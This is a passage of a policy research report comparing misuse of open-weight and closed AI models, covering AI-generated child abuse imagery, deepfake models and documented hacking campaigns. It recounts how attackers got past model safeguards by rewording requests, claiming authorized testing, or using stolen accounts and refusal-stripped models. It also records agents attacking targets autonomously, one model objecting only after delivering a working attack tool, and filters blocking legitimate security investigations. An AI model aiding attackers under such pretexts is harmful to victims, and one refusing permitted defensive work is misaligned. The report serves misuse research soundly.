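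### The counts from 2024 to 2026

*Harm without limits* (Internet Watch Foundation, 2026) describes a rapid move to video in 2025. The foundation found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a 2025 total of 8,029 still images and videos, 14% more than the year before. That implies about 7,000 in 2024, almost all of them still images.

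| Period | Realistic AI still images | AI videos |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023, one forum | 2,562 | Not counted |
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | Not given |

The number of still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025, although headlines that year announced a record. It then rose sharply. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) compares the figure for the first half of 2026 with 4,512 images in all of 2025. The IWF's own annual figure is slightly higher, at 4,586, but the monthly rate had more than doubled by either count.

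The size of an increase also depends on what the IWF counts. In the year that the number of images and videos rose by 14%, the number of reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can lead to a single image or to thousands. The IWF noticed in 2023 that offenders were more likely to share AI images in large batches than almost any other kind of material. A few prolific people can therefore greatly change a yearly total, so the totals are a better guide to how much material is circulating than to how many people are making it.

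Changes in detection could raise or lower the numbers. The IWF finds material through public reports and its own searches, and in 2023 it said it might search harder for AI images in future. Analysts also got more practice at recognizing them. But by 2025 the images had become harder to recognize. Many looked grainy and badly lit, like ordinary photographs, and analysts could often tell that an image was AI-generated only because they knew the real victim and knew that the scene had never happened. The IWF also can't see what people keep on their own devices or send through encrypted networks.

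None of this is likely to explain such a large jump in videos. The IWF was already looking for AI material in 2024, and it would have had to miss more than 99% of the videos that year for the true number to have stayed the same. Better video generators are the obvious cause. The AI videos were also more extreme. Analysts put 65% of them in the most serious category under UK law, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI.

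In the UK, under-18s can ask a service called Report Remove to take down sexual images of them. In the first half of 2026, they made 420 reports about images they believed were faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. These figures don't depend on how hard analysts search, but publicity may have encouraged more children to report, and some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

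The Internet Watch Foundation recorded 449,298 still images of child sexual abuse in 2025, and 1% of them were AI-generated, according to its report *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Even if none of those images would have been made without AI, they raised the total by only about 1%. That percentage doesn't capture an important harm to known victims, some of them now adults. Offenders have trained models on pictures of these victims and use those models to create scenes of abuse that never took place. Survivors describe this as a continuation of the abuse.

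### How many came from open models?

The IWF doesn't break down its yearly totals by model, so nobody can say what share of the 3,443 videos was made with open-weight models. Image files sometimes contain a record of the software that produced them, but users can delete it. In its 2026 report, the IWF calls open models "the tool of choice" for offenders who generate CSAM. In December 2025, its analysts found 202 models on a single dark web forum, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known victims and child actors.

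This is strong evidence about dark web forums, but most of the material in the totals seems to come from elsewhere. Over six months in 2024, 99% of the AI-generated material the IWF found was on the open web, according to Computing's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images on internet reaching "tipping point"*. People who post there may use the same tools as forum users or repost the forums' images, but they may also use websites that generate the images for them.

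Many people who make such images never download a model. Nudify services let a user upload a photo of someone clothed and get back a fake nude. In 2024, South Korean police and schools faced thousands of sexual deepfakes made and shared through Telegram networks. The cases involved more than 200 schools, universities and military units, and more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. Some service operators may run modified open models on their own servers, in which case open weights contribute indirectly, but these figures don't show how many do.

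### Models that depict real people

Hawkins and colleagues counted models instead of images. They focused mainly on add-on models, which are small files that make an open image model reliably draw a particular person. Training one takes a modest number of photos and a consumer computer. After that, anyone who downloads the file can make as many pictures of the person as they like.

The researchers first searched Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, for every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 by the end of 2024, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Not all the people depicted were famous, and at least one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

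The researchers then examined 15,349 of the more widely used variants of two open-weight model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They read each variant's name and description to decide whether it was meant to depict a real person. About 2,080 were, and 96% of those depicted women. None of the descriptions they examined mentioned the person's consent.

No study of imagery ties its cases to open weights more directly, since each of these 2,080 models is a modified version of a downloadable model. The link to abuse is less direct, because the researchers chose not to generate any images for ethical reasons and couldn't see what people did with the models they downloaded. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the Celebrity models "sexy" but less than 1% "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). Of the 2,080 models in the closer study, 257 also advertised sexual content, usually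 because the person depicted worked in pornography.

Those numbers probably understate how often the models were meant for sexual images, because Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. The 14.9 million downloads don't measure how many fake nudes people made, because one downloader might have made only harmless fan art and another thousands of sexual images. The study also missed models that people kept private or shared in closed groups.

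The timing suggests that a new open model led people to make many more deepfake models within months. Uploads of Celebrity models jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux, which produced better pictures and was cheap to customize. The share of Flux add-ons that depicted real people also rose, reaching 44% in December, so growth in Civitai's users probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

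Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai designed to make realistic images of minors. The site banned these, and said it had blocked about 400 attempts to upload models intended for CSAM. It allowed models of real adults as long as the sample pictures displayed were not sexual. A hosting site that enforces a ban can evidently keep models of minors out of easy reach, even though offenders still trade them on forums.

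### Grok and the limits of blaming openness

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a closed model from xAI, to turn photos of real women and girls into sexualized images. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

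That estimate isn't comparable with the IWF's totals, because it included people in underwear or swimwear and didn't establish how many of the images showed real people who had not consented. Still, a closed service had clearly produced abusive images on a very large scale, and it was easier to use than any downloaded model because users only had to reply to a photo with a request.

This kind of abuse therefore doesn't require an open model. A person needs a capable model without effective safeguards, and a careless company can provide one. While Grok was generating such images, an open model would have added little for someone who wanted to humiliate a woman on X and didn't mind leaving a record.

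xAI could also bring the baseline back down, because it still controlled the service. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites a news report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, and xAI announced restrictions on editing pictures of real people. No company could have removed or restricted the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's computers.

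Offenders who make CSAM responded to closed services differently. The IWF saw them warn each other against using cloud-based models such as Grok's image generator, because the company might keep records that could identify them. Some forums banned members who tried it, which suggests that a few had. For people this afraid of the police, a closed service with weak safeguards isn't a full substitute for an open model. So open weights probably still add substantially to the making of CSAM. How much they add to the making of sexualized images of adults depends heavily on how well closed services block such images.

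### Filtering after the first release

Stability AI tried to make its later models safer by leaving pornographic images out of the training data, starting with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in autumn 2022. An offender on a dark web forum complained that this made any kind of nude image much harder to produce. By this account, filtering had a bigger effect on Stable Diffusion than on the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

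But the earlier versions were already public, and people kept using them. Two years after the filtered version came out, Thorn reported in a case study for the Partnership on AI (November 2024) that models based on an unfiltered version were still the most popular means of making CSAM in dark web abuse communities. Users had trained many of these models further on adult pornography, and some on abuse images.

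The older model's training data included images of real abuse. In December 2023, researchers led by David Thiel found hundreds of known CSAM images in LAION-5B, a public collection of more than 5 billion captioned pictures that Stability AI had used, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Thiel called on legitimate sites to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion for download, Fortune (2023) reported. He expected the effects of the early training to last for some time, because removing pictures from the collection would not change a model already trained on them.

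Filtering the first version's training data would probably have helped much more. Offenders would have had to add the missing material themselves. Some could do this, as the models on the forums show, but others would have struggled, and nobody could have gone back to an unfiltered original. Filtering would have done less to prevent fake images of particular adults, because an add-on model can supply a face that was not in the original training data.

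## Why image models showed clear uplift and text models little

Open image models clearly helped people make abusive pictures, while text models released up to 2024 gave little measurable help with planning biological attacks, hacking or persuasion. Missing safeguards are unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because people removed them from both kinds of model. Casper and colleagues note that users have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

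There are four better explanations. An abusive image is itself the harm, whereas a written plan does harm only if someone carries it out. Before AI, people had poor tools for faking pictures, but they could already find plenty of written information on the web. Image models may also have become good enough for misuse by 2022, well before text models did. Finally, researchers judged image models by real incidents and text models by small trials, so part of the contrast may come from the methods. All four could be true, but they lead to different expectations about models that act as agents.

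### Steps between the output and the harm

When someone generates a fake nude of a classmate, the abuse has already happened, though sharing the picture makes it worse. Someone with a plan for a biological attack still needs materials, skill and time. Suppose that four further steps follow the plan, and that each succeeds 30% of the time if everything before it has worked. The chance of a successful attack is then:

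P(attack) = P(plan) × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3

| What the model improves | Planning succeeds | Each later step succeeds | Whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Planning only | 100% | 30% | 0.8% |
| Later steps only | 50% | 45% | 2.1% |
| Everything | 100% | 45% | 4.1% |

Perfect planning adds only 0.4 percentage points to the overall chance of success. With an image, no steps follow, so the same improvement would add 50 points. A modest improvement in every later step adds more than perfect planning does, because the gains multiply.

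Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this kind of calculation for biological attacks, but warn that it can be too reassuring because an attacker may be able to complete some steps in several ways. If a step has three independent routes, each with a 30% chance of working, and the attacker can try them all, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If two of the four later steps had three such routes, perfect planning would raise the total from 1.9% to 3.9%.

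The chain explains why better plans need not lead to many more attacks, but it does not explain the null results of 2024. RAND and OpenAI scored plans and answers, and the difficulty of later laboratory work could not have stopped a chatbot from improving those.

Propaganda is also hard to explain by the number of steps between output and harm. A false article needs readers but no laboratory, yet GPT-3's articles were no more persuasive than real propaganda. A model can add a lot when there are few steps, but only if it does the job better than people already could.

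### What people could do before

People could already make crude fake images before open image models existed. Kapoor and colleagues cite a Telegram bot that people had used by 2020 to make more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. The uplift from open image models was therefore probably smallest for crude fakes and largest for pictures that had previously taken hours of skilled editing.

Text models added less than image models because people had better alternatives to them. Much of the biological information they offer is on the web, and hackers already had free software that helped them find and exploit flaws. On the virology task for which Zhang and colleagues gave every novice the relevant paper, models provided no clear advantage, which supports this explanation.

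Measured gains from models in planning trials grew between 2023 and 2025, even though the web did not get worse. The trials used different tasks and participants, so better models may not explain all of the growth. Still, if later models clearly beat a good search engine, access to one can't be the whole reason for the early null results. The web is also a poorer alternative to models for novices than for experts.

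### When the models became good enough

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) dates the change in image generation to 2022. Earlier generators often produced obvious fakes or required a lot of expertise. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which could make nearly photographic pictures from a short description. Stability AI followed in August with the open-weight Stable Diffusion.

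OpenAI filtered DALL-E 2's training data, users' requests and the finished pictures. Researchers later got around some of these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 successfully at scale to make sexual images of particular individuals. Modified versions of Stable Diffusion, however, became effective tools for making such images. This misuse seems to have required both sufficient image quality and a model without working safeguards.

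Early misuse of Stable Diffusion mostly involved celebrities. Within weeks, new software let users train the model to reproduce an ordinary person's face from a few photos, which greatly increased the number of possible victims.

Video is the best test of whether quality matters. Fake videos and still images cause the same kind of harm, but the Internet Watch Foundation found hardly any AI abuse videos until the generators improved in 2025. Kamachee and colleagues also searched Reddit for discussion of open video models. One family of models appeared in 40% of the results on three pornographic forums, compared with 16% on three general forums. The study uses pornography as a proxy for abuse, so these shares show which models makers of pornography discuss, not how many people the models harm.

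Text models fit the pattern less well. The growing gains in attack planning and hacking suggest that earlier models were too weak. But Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trials with experts, participants did 1.82 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as well with Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so chance could explain both the rise and the dip. The results don't show a sudden jump like the one for video.

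It is also easy to define "good enough" only after uplift has appeared. Anyone can see whether a picture looks real, but there is no such simple test for biological advice. By mid-2025, leading models beat experts on several written tests, yet novices in the large laboratory trial completed the core tasks no more often with the models than without them. Someone who had set the threshold at expert-level knowledge would have expected the models to help.

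### Incidents for images, trials for text

The law is one reason researchers used such different methods. In the UK, the ban on child abuse images applied even to developers testing their own models, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). AISI has since helped shape legislation that will let authorized organizations run such tests under strict conditions.

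American testers have a similar problem. In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, legal researcher Riana Pfefferkorn says they work "with one hand tied behind their backs." Some states, such as Arkansas, make exceptions for testing, but these exceptions do not protect anyone from stricter federal law.

Biologists have the opposite problem. They can give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks, but they have almost no modern attacks to count. Bengio and colleagues add that a realistic study of weapons development could itself break national security laws or treaties banning such weapons.

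The choice of method matters because trials and incident counts measure different things. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying three quantities:

Expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Incident counts reflect all three, but an uplift trial measures only the chance of success. If text models led more people to attempt scams or hacking, no such trial would have detected it.

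A trial of visual media offers one check on how much the methods matter. In *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues (2023) gave 39 people with basic to advanced computer skills two hours to make a video of a researcher saying a sentence he had never said, using any tool they liked. Nine succeeded (23%). When 29 of them returned and received suitable tools and tutorials, 17 succeeded (59%). But human examiners flagged every video as fake or suspicious.

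People had already posted thousands of pornographic deepfakes, but on this evidence alone, deepfakes might have seemed a minor problem. The trial was a poor guide to abuse because participants had little time and had to fake both speech and video, and because a sexual image can humiliate someone even when everyone knows it is fake. The second session may make the tools look more useful than they were, since participants had already practiced and some had dropped out.

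Real-world evidence about text also looks less reassuring than the early trials. DC Weekly, the Russian propaganda site, published far more after adopting GPT-3. Bengio and colleagues judge it very likely that AI contributed to the recent rise in phishing and deepfakes, but think it played a limited part in the growth of data theft.

The methods therefore probably exaggerate the contrast between images and text, but are unlikely to have created it. The evidence on images includes models that offenders made specifically to produce abuse material, and those models are more direct evidence than any trend in incident counts.

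### What to expect from agents

In hacking, an AI agent can break into a system itself instead of only explaining how, which removes most of the steps between the model's output and the harm. If image models showed clear uplift because their output was good enough and close to the harm, cyberattacks should be the next area where uplift becomes obvious. In biology, a person must still do the laboratory work if the agent can only use a computer, so uplift should remain smaller until machines can do more of that work.

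Improvements in quality should also have more sudden effects for agents than for chatbots. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the agent cannot recover from a failure. If it completes each step 95% of the time, it finishes about 19% of attacks. At 99%, it finishes 72%. Real agents can often try again, so they need less reliability at each step, but a small improvement at every step can still take an agent from usually failing to usually succeeding.

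This may be why open models have trailed further on long attacks than on short tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of a simulated attack and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

If uplift depends on the alternatives people already had, agents should add most for people who could not use existing hacking tools. A search engine cannot run an attack for a novice, whose nearest alternative might be hiring a hacker. Experts should gain less, but elite teams seemed to gain most from agents in the hacking competition.

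If much of the contrast between image and text models comes from how uplift is measured, tests on practice networks should show large uplift well before crime statistics do. Companies may not know that an intruder used AI, and recorded attacks can rise simply because detection improves. A lack of incidents clearly attributed to AI would then be weak evidence that agents were not helping criminals.

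So far, cyberattacks have mostly followed the same pattern as images. People with an agent did much better in the November 2026 trial, and open-weight models can now take over some simulated networks on their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes steep growth in misuse incidents, particularly cyberattacks, nudification and other sexual abuse material, though better detection may account for some of it. In these areas, few further steps separate a model's output from the harm.

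### Will the contrast last?

The best argument that this difference will last even if text models improve is that an abusive image violates the person it depicts as soon as it is created, before anyone can intervene. A hacker still has to beat defenders who can use AI too, a propagandist has to reach an audience, and someone planning a biological attack has to obtain materials and work with them.

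Image and text models also differ in the hardware they need. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that many image generators could run on an iPhone or a MacBook, while the largest open text models needed far more computing power. This difference may not last if smaller text models keep improving.

Defenders could limit the harm even if hacking agents become common. In an illustrative estimate, Anterola and colleagues attribute about $68 billion a year in extra cybercrime damage to public access to a leading model, compared with a world without AI. They expect 73% of it to come from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware, where they think defenders' AI is most mature. Stopping all of that would still leave about $18 billion a year, so strong defenses against common crimes would not be enough. The estimate depends on many uncertain assumptions and does not isolate the effect of open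 weights.

The best argument that the contrast will not last is that it mainly reflected timing. Video generators seemed to add little to abuse until they improved, and then the number of abusive videos rose within a year. Hacking agents have also improved quickly. On this view, early studies of text models resemble studies of image generators before 2022, and open-weight text models will provide similar help once they catch up with the closed models that already provide it.

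This argument is more convincing for cyberattacks than for biology. Better agents can carry out more of a cyberattack directly, but much of a biological attack still happens in a laboratory. But Anterola and colleagues warn that those physical barriers are weakening. In one project, AI agents designed 92 nanobodies, small proteins that can bind to a virus, and researchers tested them in a laboratory. Another system uses smart glasses and robots to help people while they work. Neither project showed that AI could carry out a biological attack from beginning to end. If such systems spread, though, models could improve the later steps, where even modest gains would add more than perfect planning.

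## Which models malicious actors choose

Tests can show that an open-weight model is good enough to help an attacker, but not whether attackers use it. Security companies and AI developers have published many cases of hackers, spies and propagandists using AI models. Some used closed models, some used open-weight ones, and several used both.

People can use an open-weight model by downloading and running their own copy (self-hosting), through a third-party host such as Hugging Face, or through the developer's own service. Only the first two depend on published weights. DeepSeek could run its app and API while keeping its weights private, and it can log requests and ban users just as a closed provider can. A report that hackers "used DeepSeek" therefore does not by itself show that open weights helped them.

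### One hacker, 14 companies and a stolen Claude account

The most detailed case involves only closed models. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026, describes a hacker who broke into a server and used it to attack other targets. The server's owner, a friend of the researchers, copied the hacker's files, which included more than 1,000 sessions with AI agents and records of break-ins at 14 or more companies. The hacker mostly used Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.5, and sometimes OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex.

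The attacker often gave instructions as vague as "recon this", and Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote the attack code and collected the data. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he also asked Claude to edit his resume, which contained his full name. The logs contain no evidence that he made money.

Across all those sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one. The hacker claimed to be doing authorized security testing, and when a model blocked him, he usually got past it by rewording the request. Most of the blocks came when he asked how to profit from the stolen data, which a real tester has no reason to do.

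He had access to Claude, a leading closed model, through someone else's account and at that person's expense. In February 2026 he copied a software developer's entire Claude installation from a compromised server, and judging by the logs, both men were using it. His files also contained other stolen installations.

### What closed providers report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organizations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paying customer's account. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, though few real people seem to have read them.

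Anthropic says these are its most notable cases, not typical ones. Governments are also among the users. A group that the company links to Russian espionage used Claude throughout its operations against Ukrainian and other European targets. Anthropic also reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations in September 2025 and had got into a few of them.

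Google has seen similar misuse of its closed Gemini models by state-backed groups from China, Iran and North Korea. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a hacker linked to China who was refused help, then received it after claiming to be in a hacking competition. An Iranian group revealed its control server's address and an encryption key in a script it asked Gemini to work on, which helped Google disrupt the group's campaign.

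People who lose access to one closed model may try another. After OpenAI warned Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service, Anthropic found a Kenyan propaganda operation on Claude.

### Cases involving open-weight models

In August 2026 TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, described Chinese state-linked groups using DeepSeek and other open models at several stages of their attacks. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that one group used DeepSeek to write exploit code and another used it to map a company's internet domains. A third group used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system.

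TeamT5 could not always identify the model, and its published findings do not show whether the groups ran their own copies or used DeepSeek's service. It says hackers like being able to customize DeepSeek, which suggests some use the weights. It also says the groups more than doubled their attacks after adopting AI, but they may have had other reasons to attack more often. At least one Chinese group tracked by TeamT5 chose Claude Code instead and got past its safeguards by posing as an engineer running security tests.

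The access route is clearer in a July 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A hacker in China connected DeepSeek to an agent program and sent it orders through Telegram. In one session, the agent chose targets, downloaded public attack code and tried to use it, apparently without further instructions. These attacks failed because of how the targets had set up their software. Working manually, the hacker took data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

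The hacker's settings show a direct connection to DeepSeek's own service. The hacker could have gotten the same help even if DeepSeek had never published any weights, so this case is evidence about a permissive provider, not about open release.

The hacker had also set up Claude Code and Codex. The surviving Claude sessions contain little more than connection tests. OpenAI told Unit 42 that it had refused some requests and disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks the hacker probably settled on DeepSeek because it had the fewest safeguards. Codex had access to the folders where the hacker kept the attack code, so it may still have contributed to the successful manual attacks, but the hacker had turned off its local logging.

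Some malware calls a model while it runs. In June 2025 the Google Threat Intelligence Group found that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using malware of this kind against Ukraine. The program used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, to write short commands for collecting documents and system information. It reached the model through Hugging Face, probably with stolen access codes. This case depended on published weights, but the uplift was probably small, because a programmer could easily have written those commands in advance. Another experimental program used Gemini to disguise its own code, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

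The security company Recorded Future reported in 2025 that the influence network CopyCop was running its own copies of Meta's Llama 3, altered to remove refusals. Researchers have linked the network to DC Weekly, the propaganda site that had used OpenAI's GPT-3. The switch fits Musser's prediction that propagandists will accept a slightly worse model to avoid monitoring.

Some people use a closed model to build a system and a local model to run it. A consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to write surveillance software covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on local models at the agency's own site and can produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the consultant, which interrupted the design work but did not stop the agency from using the platform.

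| Case | Model | Where the model ran | Did it depend on published weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker in the OALABS logs | Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex | Developers' services | No |
| Hacker in the Unit 42 report | Mainly DeepSeek | DeepSeek's service | No |
| Chinese groups tracked by TeamT5 | Often DeepSeek | Unclear | Unclear |
| APT28's malware | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Hugging Face | Yes |
| CopyCop | Altered Llama 3 | Its own servers | Yes |
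| Mali's surveillance platform | Unnamed local models | The agency's own site | Almost certainly |

People may not know which model they are using unless they run downloaded weights themselves. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own. Anthropic competes with both companies, so its account is not neutral. If it is true, some people who thought they were using DeepSeek were getting help from Claude. Anthropic also found criminals selling cheap "Claude" access that led to a different model.

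### Why the known cases lean toward closed models

Providers of closed models find abuse in their own logs far more easily than anyone finds abuse of open-weight models run on private computers, so closed models may look more popular with criminals than they are.

Suppose 1,000 criminals use AI, half of them through closed services and half on their own copies of open-weight models. Closed providers catch 20% of the criminals using their services, and investigators recover files from 1% of those using open-weight models. The public then learns of 100 closed cases and 5 open ones, so closed models account for about 95% of the known cases even though only half of the criminals used them.

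A bigger dataset from a closed provider has the same problem. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity over one year, and found that 80% had misused Claude Code. This helps explain how people misuse Claude, but everyone in the sample had chosen Claude, so it can't show how often malicious actors choose other models. The sample was also limited to accounts with enough detail to classify.

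Anthropic can detect the use of local models only when their users also use Claude, because it has no logs of work done entirely on local models. That is how it learned about the Malian platform, and about a Chinese military researcher who ran a private model alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defenses.

Files that attackers leave behind are better evidence, because they can reveal self-hosted models too. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, a security research group, published a study of AI logs that attackers had accidentally exposed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers mostly used closed models. But Talos studied the traces that cloud-based tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini leave on a computer, so its sample also leaned toward closed models.

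Recovered files also come disproportionately from careless attackers. The hacker in the OALABS case left his logs on someone else's server. In the Unit 42 case, the DeepSeek agent exposed the operation by sharing the hacker's entire home folder on the internet. A disciplined group that runs a local model and deletes its files may never appear in a study of recovered files.

Results can also depend on which groups researchers watch. TeamT5 follows Chinese groups, which have good reasons to use Chinese models, so its findings probably overstate how often hackers elsewhere choose DeepSeek. The published cases show that criminals and governments use both open-weight and closed models, but they can't show what share use each.

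### Reasons for choosing either kind

Closed models attract malicious actors mainly because of their quality. Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran and by Chinese-controlled companies, but people in both countries go to some trouble to use it, even though they could download capable open-weight models for free. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and failed. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, calls Western models "highly sought-after" but says their safeguards take much more effort to bypass.

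Open-weight models have less of a cost advantage than they seem to, because large ones need expensive hardware. By August 2026, TeamT5 had not recorded any attack using Kimi K3, and it believed the model cost too much for hackers to run. A hosted open-weight model can be very cheap, as AISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed, but the host can see the requests. Someone with a stolen Claude account can use a closed model for free.

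Stolen accounts also weaken two other reasons for self-hosting. A provider that notices abuse will first see the legitimate owner's name. If it shuts the account down, the thief can switch to another stolen one. Anthropic describes a criminal market where brokers sell stolen access to AI services, and Axios reports that some hackers in the Talos study also appeared to be using compromised company accounts.

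But a stolen account does not hide the requests. The provider can still read them, recognize a pattern and tell the police or the victim. A private copy of an open-weight model is safer for people who fear this more than they value a better model, such as offenders who make child abuse images. A government agency that processes citizens' phone records also has reasons to keep a foreign company from seeing them.

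A private copy is also more dependable, because its developer can't cut off the user and it works without an internet connection. Anthropic describes a group of Russian freelancers who were building attack drones with a small language model on board. A cloud service would be a poor choice for this because drones often lose contact with their operators.

These reasons suggest that attackers will tend to use closed models for difficult work such as writing new software, especially if they have stolen access, and open-weight models for routine work that must stay private or keep running for a long time. The Malian platform and CopyCop's switch fit this pattern, but a handful of cases can't show how common it is.

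### Do weak safeguards on closed models make openness irrelevant?

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) uses the OALABS case to argue that people overemphasize safeguards. The hacker used models with supposedly robust protections and met almost no resistance. Uren thinks he could easily have automated his attacks to the same degree with Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own computers. If so, it made little difference to this hacker whether anyone had published a model's weights.

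The logic is sound, but whether it holds in a given case depends on how often the closed model's safeguards work. Suppose a hacker would succeed 40% of the time with a closed model if it never refused, and 35% of the time with a slightly weaker open one. If safeguards stop 1% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked, the closed model's success rate falls to 39.6%, and the open model adds nothing. If they stop half, the rate falls to 20%, and the open model adds 15 percentage points. The open model becomes the better choice once safeguards stop more than one in eight of those attempts.

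Other evidence supports Uren's view that the real figure was low for hacking in early 2026. Cisco Talos found that attackers across many platforms got help by claiming to own a system or have permission to test it. In one case, a model objected to building a tool for flooding websites with traffic only after it had delivered a working version.

However, one successful hacker is a poor measure of how well safeguards work. Someone Claude had blocked in the first session would not have left 1,000 sessions behind. The people who gave up or switched models are missing from the OALABS logs, though a few appear elsewhere. One Spanish-speaking attacker in the Talos study spent a long time trying to persuade a model to help break into apps, then moved to an "uncensored" one and made quick progress. Talos does not identify that model or say whether its weights were public, but the safeguards clearly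 affected which model the attacker used.

Nobody has repeated the attacks with Qwen or Kimi on similar targets, so Uren's comparison hasn't been tested directly either. OALABS Research thought a less restrictive model such as Kimi could probably have done the same work, which is plausible because the best open-weight models came close to Opus 4.5 in AISI's tests. The DeepSeek agent in the Unit 42 case didn't break into anything, but it faced different systems and might have succeeded against weaker ones.

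The argument also depends on which closed models people can use. OALABS notes that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were already at least a generation old. Newer models have stricter safeguards, as OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Astra showed. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models in the cases it reported through August 2026. The safeguards may have worked, attackers may have had less access to those models, or Anthropic may have missed some abuse.

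Stricter safeguards can block legitimate security work. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, the company's security team asked Claude Opus and Fable to analyze the attack logs. Both requests failed because Anthropic's filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The team used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware instead. Claude also repeatedly blocked OALABS's work on a tool for analyzing the stolen sessions, although the safeguards had let through an attacker who sounded like a defender.

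Uren sees this as a basic limit, because a criminal and a professional tester can make the same request with different intentions. This is a good argument about hacking, but a much weaker one about child abuse images, which almost no user has a legitimate reason to request. Providers can also look beyond the wording of each request by checking who a customer is, reserving advanced hacking help for verified professionals, or noticing that one account is attacking many unrelated companies.

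Uren is therefore probably right about ordinary hacking in the first half of 2026, when a plausible story or a stolen account was often enough to get help from a good closed model. If the stricter safeguards on newer models hold up, more attackers will have a reason to choose open weights. His main recommendation, that governments focus on securing computer systems, makes sense either way, because people have already downloaded capable open-weight models.

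## What a null result can and cannot show

RAND's attack-planning trial, Meta's hacking trial and Active Site's eight-week laboratory trial all found no statistically significant effect on their main measures. Such a result can mean that the model barely helped, but it can also mean that the trial had too few people to detect a real effect, or that its participants, tasks or models were too unlike those in real misuse.

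### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually aim for 80% statistical power, which means accepting a one-in-five chance of missing an effect of the size they are looking for. Active Site had about 76 people in each group, and 6.6% of those without models finished the core tasks. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, a normal approximation gives the smallest rise that such a trial could reliably detect:

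Smallest detectable rise ≈ (1.64 + 0.84) × √[(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 76] ≈ 0.134

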